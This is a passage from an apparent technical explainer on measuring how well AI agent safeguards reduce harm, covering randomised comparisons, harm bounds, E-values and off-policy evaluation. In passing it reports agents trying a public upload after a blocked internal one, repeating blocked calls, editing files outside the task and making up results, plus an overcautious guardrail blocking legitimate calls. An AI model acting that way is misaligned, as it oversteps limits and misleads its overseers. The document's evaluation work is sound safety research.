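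In the conflict setting, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those cases the agent then achieved the outcome the user had authorised. It also blocked 9 authorised proposals, and the user did not get the authorised outcome in any of those cases. Precision among these 22 blocks was 59%, but precision does not measure whether the user got the authorised outcome after a block.

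The researchers also found a bug in the version they tested. After some blocks, the next batch of tool calls skipped the usual check. Eighteen sensitive calls ran unchecked as a result, and two of them produced the unauthorised outcome. Only two runs with AttriGuard switched on ended in that outcome, so the bug may account for both.

Results after a block vary with the safeguard. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two guards on their simulated retail agents. Both explained each block to the agent and suggested a next step. Among episodes that included a block, 91.7% still ended in the correct state with a rule-based guard, compared with 64.6% with a language model as the checker. In 8.1% of benign episodes, the language model never approved a call that the customer was entitled to, and 100 of those 101 episodes failed.

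Agents do worse when a refusal comes without guidance. The most common failure that *MENTOR* (2026) reports for other guardrails is stalling, in which the agent repeats the blocked call, or tries other blocked calls, until its budget runs out. In one case, the guardrail DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row on the mistaken ground that the agent first had to ask the user for confirmation. A block log would show 50 false blocks for one lost task. *MENTOR* proposes a system that suggests a specific call it would allow instead.

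In Claude Code, three blocks in a row or 20 in a session return the agent to manual approval. Anthropic's hired testers missed most dangerous commands, so a person may later approve some of what auto mode blocked. An obstacle can also lead an agent to do something worse. In another incident Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that too, but a mistaken block could easily lead an agent to try a similarly harmful workaround.

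### Comparing runs with and without the safeguard

A company can measure a safeguard's net effect on harm by switching it on for a random half of its runs and comparing how many runs in each half end in harm. Because the assignment is random, the difference estimates the safeguard's net effect, including the effects of retries, workarounds and any damage the blocks themselves cause. The company doesn't need to know the safeguard's precision or what any blocked action would have done.

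Suppose 60 of 1,000 runs end in harm without the safeguard and 20 of 1,000 with it. The safeguard reduces the harm rate by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 5.7 points.

The AttriGuard experiment made a similar comparison, with the same tasks in both conditions and 70 runs in each cell:

| Outside text | Unauthorised outcome, off → on | Authorised outcome, off → on |
|---|---|---|
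| Clean | 0 → 0 | 41 → 35 |
| Agrees with the user | 0 → 0 | 60 → 52 |
| Conflicts with the user | 17 → 2 | 38 → 47 |

When the outside text conflicted with the user, the unauthorised outcome was 21 percentage points less common with AttriGuard, with an interval of 4 to 43 points. The authorised outcome was 13 points more common, but that interval runs from −11 to 39, so AttriGuard may have made no difference or reduced it. The researchers had expected AttriGuard to reduce authorised outcomes more under conflict than when the outside text agreed with the user, but they found the reverse.

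In the other two settings there were no unauthorised outcomes to prevent, and users lost 14 authorised outcomes in 140 runs. That 10% loss could be noise. But if it is real and one run in 100 faces an attack, then over 10,000 runs AttriGuard would prevent about 21 unauthorised outcomes and users would lose about 990 authorised ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad the unauthorised outcomes are.

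The unprotected runs in such an experiment can do real damage, so the company may have to use a test environment or include only low-stakes tools. The experiment will probably miss rare disasters. An accident that happens in one unprotected run in 20,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing among 1,000 of them, so the experiment would provide little evidence about the million-dollar actions that accounted for most of the dollar ceiling. The runs also mustn't affect one another. If an unprotected agent deletes a table that a protected agent needs, the resulting harm is counted against the protected group. Assigning whole teams with separate systems to one group or the other would avoid this but leave fewer independent comparisons.

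The company should also count every run it assigned. Hashemi Rad and colleagues exclude episodes in which the agent hands the customer to a human before the attack starts. With one agent model, the number of these episodes rose from 2 to 29 when they added the model-based checker. They point out that part of the checker's apparent success came from agents giving up early.

### How many runs did the safeguard make worse?

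A safeguard can make some runs worse even when the net reduction is 4 points. For example, a block halfway through a data transfer might leave a system in a broken state. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives bounds on how many such cases there could be.

Every run belongs to one of four groups. Some end in harm only without the safeguard, so the safeguard saves them (share s). Some end in harm only with it, so it makes them worse (share w). Some end in harm either way (share a), and the rest never do. In the example:

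s + a = 6%

w + a = 2%

The experiment supplies two equations for three unknowns. But a cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed 2%, because only 2% of runs end in harm with the safeguard. That leaves these possibilities, along with everything in between:

| Harmed either way (a) | Saved (s) | Made worse (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 2% | 4% | 0% |

The safeguard therefore saved between 4% and 6% of runs and made between 0% and 2% worse. More generally, if r₀ is the harm rate without the safeguard and r₁ the rate with it:

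max(0, r₁ − r₀) ≤ w ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀)

The upper limit holds because a run the safeguard made worse must be harmed with it and unharmed without it. The saved share s always equals w plus the net reduction, r₀ − r₁.

Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp. They shrink to a single value only in special cases, such as a safeguard that eliminates all harm, where w must be zero.

Recorded features can still narrow these bounds. Suppose half of the runs are coding tasks, where the safeguard cuts the harm rate from 11% to 1%, and half are customer service, where it raises the rate from 1% to 3%. The overall rates are still 6% and 2%. But the safeguard must have made at least 2% of the customer-service runs worse, or 1% of all runs, so the overall range for w is 1% to 2% instead of 0% to 2%.

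Kallus found something similar in data from a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Moving everyone from privately run to publicly run counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. The overall rates were consistent with nobody being worse off. But after he accounted for people's recorded characteristics, the lower bound on the share who would be worse off was above zero, even allowing for sampling error.

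He also warns that the bounds don't identify those people and apply only to the population in the experiment. Both limits also apply to bounds on agent runs. If the 2% of runs that a safeguard makes worse all belong to one customer, the company would presumably want to know, but it couldn't learn this from the harm rates alone.

### The same task run both ways

A researcher can give an agent the same task with and without a safeguard, whereas a job-seeker can only go through one programme at a time. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) used this paired design to test 15 sets of written instructions learned from 461 records of past failures. They ran 100 coding tasks three times in each condition, from identical starting files, and added an adversarial step to every task, such as an unsafe request or a command that didn't exist. AgentGuard doesn't block actions itself, so it isn't a safeguard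 in the sense used so far, but the same design would suit one.

Abnormal behaviour, such as changing files outside the task or making up results, fell from 207 of 300 runs (69%) to 80 of 300 (27%). The results by task were:

| | Abnormal with AgentGuard | Not abnormal with AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal without AgentGuard | 33 tasks | 41 tasks |
| Not abnormal without AgentGuard | 3 tasks | 23 tasks |

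Dai and Wang reported 74 abnormal tasks without AgentGuard and 36 with it. From these totals alone, Kallus's bounds would allow up to 26 tasks to have gotten worse and between 38 and 64 to have improved. Comparing each task with and without AgentGuard shows that 3 got worse and 41 improved. Agents are partly random, however, so some of the changes in both groups may be due to chance.

Three reviewers also read the records and judged what AgentGuard had changed in each of its 300 runs. They found 129 safety gains and 7 safety losses, a net gain of 122 runs, close to the difference of 127 in the raw counts. They found 55 runs in which AgentGuard caused the agent to leave legitimate work undone, including 29 of the runs with a safety gain. The reviewers could see which runs had the extra instructions, and this may have influenced their judgments. The 69% is far higher than ordinary work would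 produce, because every task contained a trap.

Overall, the share of runs that did everything right rose from 22% to 35%, but completed legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%. A company that tracked only safety would have missed the unfinished work, and one that tracked only completed legitimate work might have scrapped AgentGuard.

### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Most companies haven't run an experiment and have only records from people who chose to use a safeguard and people who didn't. Anthropic published such a comparison for auto mode. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, and included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

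Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions. These figures cover whole sessions, so they include whatever the agent did after a block, which precision leaves out. However, they compare auto mode with manual approval, not with having no safeguard.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with auto mode. Epidemiologists often summarise this risk with an E-value. It is a kind of breakdown value, the smallest strength of unrecorded confounding that could explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR, *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula:

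E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Here RR is 6.3 / 2.4, or about 2.6, and the E-value is about 4.7. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole gap only if it were at least 4.7 times as common in manual sessions and made serious harm at least 4.7 times as likely, or if one ratio were lower and the other high enough to compensate.

Differences in how often sessions involve production systems could explain the gap, even with an E-value of 4.7. That value would reassure many epidemiologists, because few hidden factors multiply the risk of a disease that much, but working on production could multiply the risk of severity 7 harm by far more. Severity 7 means damage on the scale of a production database, which a session can hardly cause without touching a production system. If serious harm happened only in production sessions, manual sessions would need to involve production just 2.6 times as often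 to produce the entire gap.

That is quite plausible, since Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But Anthropic also reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, and differences in production work would less easily explain a gap in minor harm.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, acknowledge that people can misuse E-values and suggest that they need reporting guidelines. One danger is treating an E-value of 4.7 as large or small without asking which hidden factors are likely.

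### What the E-value leaves out

The figure of 4.7 does not account for chance. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded. With 1,000 sessions in each group, the lower end of the confidence interval for the risk ratio would be about 1.7, and the E-value for that end would be 2.7. With 200 in each group, the interval would include 1, meaning no difference between the groups.

It also doesn't account for how sessions came to be flagged. Suppose 63 in every 100,000 sessions do serious harm in both modes, and the pipeline flags all of them. Suppose it also flags 937 harmless sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 2,562 per 100,000 in auto mode, perhaps because a denial by the classifier is itself a reason to flag a session. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions, as Anthropic reported, even though auto mode made no difference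 to the rate of serious harm. If the pipeline was less likely to flag harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

*Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) gives a similar summary number for selection bias. It covers four associations, which are how strongly some unrecorded factor is linked to harm and to being flagged in each mode. For a risk ratio of 2.6, selection could explain the whole gap between the modes if all four associations were about 2.6.

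The model's grades may also be wrong, which would distort the comparison if the model made different mistakes in the two groups. For example, people who plan to leave an agent alone may write fuller instructions, and the model may then count more of the harm in auto mode as something the user asked for.

These problems can occur together, and then each one can be weaker. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, extend the E-value to such combinations. Applying their formulas to Anthropic's risk ratio gives:

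| Possible explanation for the gap | Sessions the conclusion is about | Strength needed for each association |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded differences between the groups | All | 4.7 |
| Which sessions the pipeline flags | All | 2.6 |
| Unrecorded differences and grading errors | Flagged only | 2.0 |
| Unrecorded differences, flagging and grading errors | All | 1.6 |

The last row involves seven associations, which are unlikely to all act in the same direction with equal strength. Smith and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which they regard as a rough guide. Still, 1.6 is modest, so it would be rash to conclude from this evidence that auto mode more than halves serious harm.

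Anthropic could have obtained much better evidence from its own rollout, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. If it had given a random half of accounts the new default a month before the others, comparing the two halves would have measured the new default's effect, even though some users would have switched modes. Grading a random sample of all sessions, in addition to the flagged ones, would also have removed the flagging problem.

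## Evaluating a changed safeguard on old logs

A company can test a new version of its safeguard on the old log before switching it on. It runs the stored proposals through the new version, without executing them, and records which ones that version would block. Researchers call this offline (or off-policy) evaluation, because they judge one decision rule, or "policy", from data collected under another. The company can grade the new version's blocks on actions the old version allowed, but not on actions the old version also blocked.

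### A version that blocks twice as much

Suppose the new version would block 2,000 of the 100,000 proposals in the running example:

| | Old version blocked | Old version allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version would block | 800 (harm unknown) | 1,200 (60 harmful) | 2,000 |
| New version would allow | 200 (harm unknown) | 97,800 (39 harmful) | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

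Let s be the number of harmful actions among the 800 that both versions block. The new version's precision is then:

(60 + s) / 2,000

Since s can be anything from 0 to 800, precision is between 3% and 43%. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 800 of the 2,000 blocks, or 40%, have hidden outcomes. If the old version had allowed all 2,000 actions that the new version blocks, the company would know the precision exactly. If the new version had dropped some of the old blocks and added none, its precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

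The old log also gives a lower bound on the new version's detection rate, but not on the old version's. In the worst case, none of the 800 actions that both versions block was harmful, and all 200 released actions were. The new version would then catch 60 of 299 harmful actions, or 20%.

### Comparing the two versions

The company mostly wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. The obvious method is to subtract the old version's precision range from the new version's. The old version's precision is between 0 and 100%, and the new version's is between 3% and 43%, so the difference could be from −97 to +43 percentage points.

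But a difference of −97 points would require the 800 shared actions to be harmless in the new version's calculation and harmful in the old version's. They are the same actions, so the company should use the same s in both. If r is the number of harmful actions among the 200 released ones, the difference is:

(60 + s) / 2,000 − (s + r) / 1,000 = 3% − s / 2,000 − r / 1,000

The difference is largest, at +3 points, when s and r are both zero, and smallest, at 3 − 40 − 20 = −57 points, when s is 800 and r is 200. The new version is more precise only if s + 2r is below 60, which would mean that fewer than 60 of the old version's 1,000 blocks were right.

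The same correction helps with some measures and not others:

| Change from old version to new | Subtracting separate ranges | Using the same s and r for both |
|---|---|---|
| Block precision | −97 to +43 points | −57 to +3 points |
| Detection rate | −71 to +96 points | −47 to +61 points |
| Allowed harm rate | −0.06 to +0.14 points | −0.06 to +0.14 points |

The shared blocks still slightly affect precision, because each is one of 2,000 blocks for the new version and one of 1,000 for the old. They don't affect how many harmful actions get through, since both versions stop them. The old version let through 99 harmful actions and the new one would let through 39 + r, so the change is r − 60, which could be anywhere from −60 to +140.

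A less precise safeguard can therefore still be better. If the company values a prevented harm at 50 false blocks, the new version is an improvement as long as no more than 40 of the 200 released actions would do harm. Experts could settle this by grading those 200 actions, without grading the 800 shared ones. Without grading, the company could use the odds ratio Γ. The new version would let through fewer harmful actions than the old one if the odds of harm were less than about 430 times as high among the released actions as among those the old version allowed. The ratio may well be that low, since the new version classified the released actions as safe.

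### The general result

Guerdan and colleagues prove how much the correction helps for each measure. In their notation, decision 1 means the outcome becomes known, as when doctors enrol a patient in a programme, so a block is decision 0. If outcome 1 means "harmless if run", block precision is the share of decision-0 cases with outcome 0. They call this the negative predictive value, which is easy to misread because a block might look like a safeguard's positive result.

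For this measure, the theorem guarantees that the corrected range is narrower by at least:

2α / (the larger of the two block rates)

Here α is the width of the uncertainty about the cases that both policies block, as a share of all cases. In the example, α is 800 in 100,000, or 0.8%, and the larger block rate is 2%. The guaranteed narrowing is 2 × 0.8 / 2, or 80 points, which is exactly the drop in width from 140 points to 60. The theorem gives no improvement for the positive predictive value, which here is the share of allowed actions that are harmless, so the last row of the table didn't change.

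Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew every outcome. They looked at the difference between two policies' true-positive rates, for example the share of sick patients each policy would test. The corrected range for this difference excluded zero for values of Tan's sensitivity parameter Λ up to 2.3, whereas separate ranges did so only up to 1.4. In small samples, though, the separate ranges contained the true difference more often, because their extra width left room for estimation error.

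Guerdan and colleagues used the synthetic patient records described earlier to compare doctors' enrolment decisions with the risk score alone. Doctors had enrolled only about 1% of patients, so almost every outcome was missing and the ranges were useless without strong assumptions. To demonstrate the method, they kept all 452 enrolled patients and a random 2,000 of the others, which raised the enrolment rate to 18%, and set Λ to 1.2. The corrected range showed that a smaller share of the score's refusals than of the doctors' would have been right, both overall and in every subgroup except White patients under 65. Separate ranges supported that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. They do not treat the result as an evaluation of the real programme.

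### Weighting the actions that ran

These bounds don't depend on how closely the released actions resemble actions that ran. Suppose the 200 released actions are all refunds of one kind, and human reviewers working for the old safeguard had approved another 50 refunds of the same kind, 2 of which were harmful. The reviewers approved 50 of 250, or 20%, so each approved refund can represent five. The 2 harmful refunds then represent 10 among the 250, which leaves 8 among the 200 that the reviewers blocked. On this estimate, the new version would let through 52 fewer harmful actions than the old one.

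Inverse-propensity weighting gives each observed outcome a weight of 1 / e, where the propensity e is the probability that the old policy would make the logged decision. To estimate total harm under a new safeguard, the company adds up the weights of the harmful actions that ran and that the new safeguard would also allow. The method assumes that, among refunds with the same recorded features, the reviewers' choices were unrelated to harm.

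If the reviewers knew something that the log doesn't show, the true propensities differ from 20%. Tan's model limits the difference by letting the odds of approval be off by a factor of at most Λ, which puts each weight in a range:

1 + (1/e − 1) / Λ ≤ weight ≤ 1 + Λ(1/e − 1)

With e = 20% and Λ = 2, each weight is between 3 and 9 instead of exactly 5. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, turned this into a simple procedure. The highest possible harm rate comes from giving the harmful refunds a weight of 9 and the harmless ones a weight of 3, then dividing the harmful weight by the total, which gives 18 / 162, or 11.1%. Reversing the weights gives the lowest possible rate, 6 / 438, or 1.4%. The estimate without hidden factors was 4%. Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework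 for Confounding Robust Inference*, credit the 2017 procedure with reviving interest in Tan's model.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, used the same limits on the weights to search for a new policy instead of evaluating a given one. Their method picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as the current standard of care. If the data can't support any improvement, it stays with the baseline.

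Their main example shows why this caution can matter. An observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but in the parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the hormone treatment early because heart disease was more common among the women taking it. Kallus and Zhou built a partly simulated dataset from the two studies and trained treatment policies on the confounded part. Standard methods produced policies that did harm when tested against the trial data, while the cautious method could still improve on the baseline.

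### Why the early bounds were too wide

In the refund example, the 50 approved refunds have to represent all 250 refunds of this kind in the log, so their weights must add up to 250. The weights add up to 162 for the highest estimate and 438 for the lowest, so neither set can be correct.

If the weights must add up to 250, the two harmful refunds can still have weights of 9, for a harm rate of 18 / 250, or 7.2%. The lowest possible rate is 6 / 250, or 2.4%. Between 4 and 16 of the 200 released refunds would then be harmful, so the new version would let through 44 to 56 fewer harmful actions. (This is before sampling error, which is large with only two harmful cases. The confidence interval for the 4% alone runs from about 0.5% to 14%.)

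Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, found that this problem is general. The weights have to reproduce the log's actual counts for every combination of recorded features, which can mean infinitely many conditions. Tan had noticed these conditions but thought it impractical to impose them all. Dorn and Guo proved that imposing one condition is enough to give the same bounds as imposing them all. The analyst first predicts a particular quantile of the outcome from the recorded features. When Λ is 2, for example, this is the level that two-thirds of outcomes fall below. The weighted average of these predictions must then equal their ordinary average over all cases.

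The gain is largest when the recorded features predict the outcome well. In one of Dorn and Guo's examples, Λ is 2 and the sharp range for an average outcome is −0.27 to 0.27. The earlier method gives a range at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, where σ is the standard deviation of a recorded feature that predicts the outcome. If σ is 3, the earlier method's range is at least −0.85 to 0.85. An analyst using the wider range might wrongly conclude that a small amount of hidden confounding could overturn a result. If the analyst predicts the quantile badly, the new method tends to give a range that is too wide rather than too narrow.

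*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) extends sharp bounds to the search for new policies. It derives a direct formula for a policy's worst-case value, so the computer no longer has to search for the worst weights while it searches for the best policy. The paper's estimator has the lowest possible variance among unbiased estimators. The method allows more than two possible decisions, which would suit a safeguard that can allow an action, block it or ask the user.

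In their simulations, they gave the robust methods the correct sensitivity value and measured how much each learned policy improved on random choice. When that value was 8, their policy's improvement was 0.66, compared with 0.22 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 0.07 for methods that ignored hidden factors. When it was 2, ignoring hidden factors worked best (1.31, against 1.12 for their method), so protecting against a small amount of confounding can reduce a policy's performance more than the confounding itself does.

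Two things limit how useful this work is to a company. The proof for the estimator requires outcomes to vary smoothly around the relevant quantile. In the running example, more than 99% of allowed actions did no harm, so the loss at the two-thirds quantile is zero and the condition fails. For a yes-or-no label, counting within each group, as in the refund example, already gives the sharp range without the estimator.

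Hess and colleagues' formula for comparing a new policy with a baseline subtracts one policy's lowest value from the other's highest, so it allows for a difference even when the two policies are identical. A company comparing two similar safeguards would do better to first set aside the decisions on which they agree, as Guerdan and colleagues do.

### Runs with many decisions

What an agent does next depends on whether the safeguard allows or blocks its action, but the comparison so far has treated the 100,000 proposals as fixed. To estimate how often whole runs would end in harm under the new version, an analyst could look for old runs in which the old safeguard happened to make every decision the new one would have made. The weight for such a run is the product of the weights for its steps, so errors in those weights multiply. If each of ten weights could be wrong by a factor of 2, the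 product could be wrong by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that is easy to adapt to a safeguard. Suppose half of all users are attackers whose sessions always end in harm, and the other half are honest users whose sessions never do, whatever the human reviewer decides. The reviewer has a vague sense of who is honest, and approves each step with probability two-thirds for honest users and one-third for attackers. The log doesn't record this impression.

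Among sessions in which the reviewer approved all ten steps, honest users outnumber attackers by 1,024 to 1. An analyst using only these sessions would estimate that a safeguard that allows everything leads to harm in 0.1% of sessions, but the true figure is 50%.

When Λ is 2, a factor of 2 per step is close to the worst case, which applies to decisions the old safeguard rarely made. If the old safeguard allowed a kind of action 99% of the time, then by the weight formula a Λ of 2 changes the weight by only about 1%, or about 10% over ten such steps. Most of an agent's steps are routine, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the few where the new version would do something the old one seldom did.

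Namkoong and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that hidden factors can affect only one decision, at a known step. Their main example is the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They assume that a doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded illnesses, but that later treatment follows standard protocols. A safeguard would fit this assumption if a person approved the agent's plan at the start and a program with fully logged inputs made the later decisions.

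In a simulation of up to five steps, their bounds showed that early antibiotics were better until the confounding, measured by Rosenbaum's Γ, reached 5.6. With a simple adjustment of the weights, the limit was 1.75. In a two-step simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, the limits were 2.78 with their method and 1.32 with the simple adjustment. Beyond about ten steps, too few old runs matched the new policy for reliable estimates.

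Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow hidden factors at every step of an endless process, but assume that past actions don't influence them. Without this "memoryless" assumption, they warn, an analyst might have to be "exponentially conservative". One of their tests uses a small grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent west. The old policy had data on the wind that the analyst lacks, but each gust is independent of everything before it.

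Bruns-Smith also assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, and adds an optional second limit on how strongly this factor can affect what happens next. In one grid task, the lower bound on a new policy's value fell below the old policy's value before Γ reached 3. When he allowed the hidden factor to at most double or halve the odds of each next step, the bound stayed above the old policy's value for every Γ he tried, up to 10. Engineers might be able to justify such a limit for some tools, because they know what the tools can change.

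He then compared his lower bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues, who don't assume fresh draws. Hidden factors affected only the first step in this test, and higher values are better:

| Task | Estimate ignoring hidden factors | Bruns-Smith's lower bound | Namkoong and colleagues' lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem, 5 steps | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Graph, 4 steps | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
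| Discrete MC, 20 steps | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |
| Gridworld, 8 steps | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

In the 20-step task, the old policy scores about −18, so a lower bound of −16.0 shows that the new policy is better, but a lower bound of −64.5 does not. The gap between the bounds is partly because the two methods define Γ differently. When Bruns-Smith gave both methods the same value, the other method's bounds improved on the first two tasks but remained unusable on the last two.

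Even with fresh draws, his bounds widened as he lengthened two of the tasks to 200 steps, especially when Γ was 10. Kallus and Zhou's bounds for an endless process were even looser, possibly because they apply to a long-run average rather than a total that gives later steps less weight.

Treating hidden factors as fresh draws at each step describes most agent sessions poorly, because a user's intentions, or an attacker's control over a web page that the agent keeps reading, usually last from one step to the next. Kallus and Zhou write that a trait fixed for each person also fits their assumption, but Bruns-Smith's bounds do not cover such traits.

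A company can avoid most of these assumptions by setting aside the runs in which the two versions of its safeguard never disagree. Suppose the 100,000 proposals came from 10,000 runs, and the 1,400 actions on which the versions disagree all fall in 300 of them. In the other 9,700 runs, the new version would have made the same decisions, so the outcomes would have been the same, provided that runs don't affect one another. If 40 of the 300 runs ended in harm under the old version, the new version could at best prevent harm in all 40, and at worst prevent none and cause harm in the other 260. The share of all runs that end in harm would therefore change by between −0.4 and +2.6 percentage points, however long the runs are and whatever the reviewers knew. To narrow that range, the company could restart the 300 runs in a sandbox from the first disagreement, with the new version switched on.
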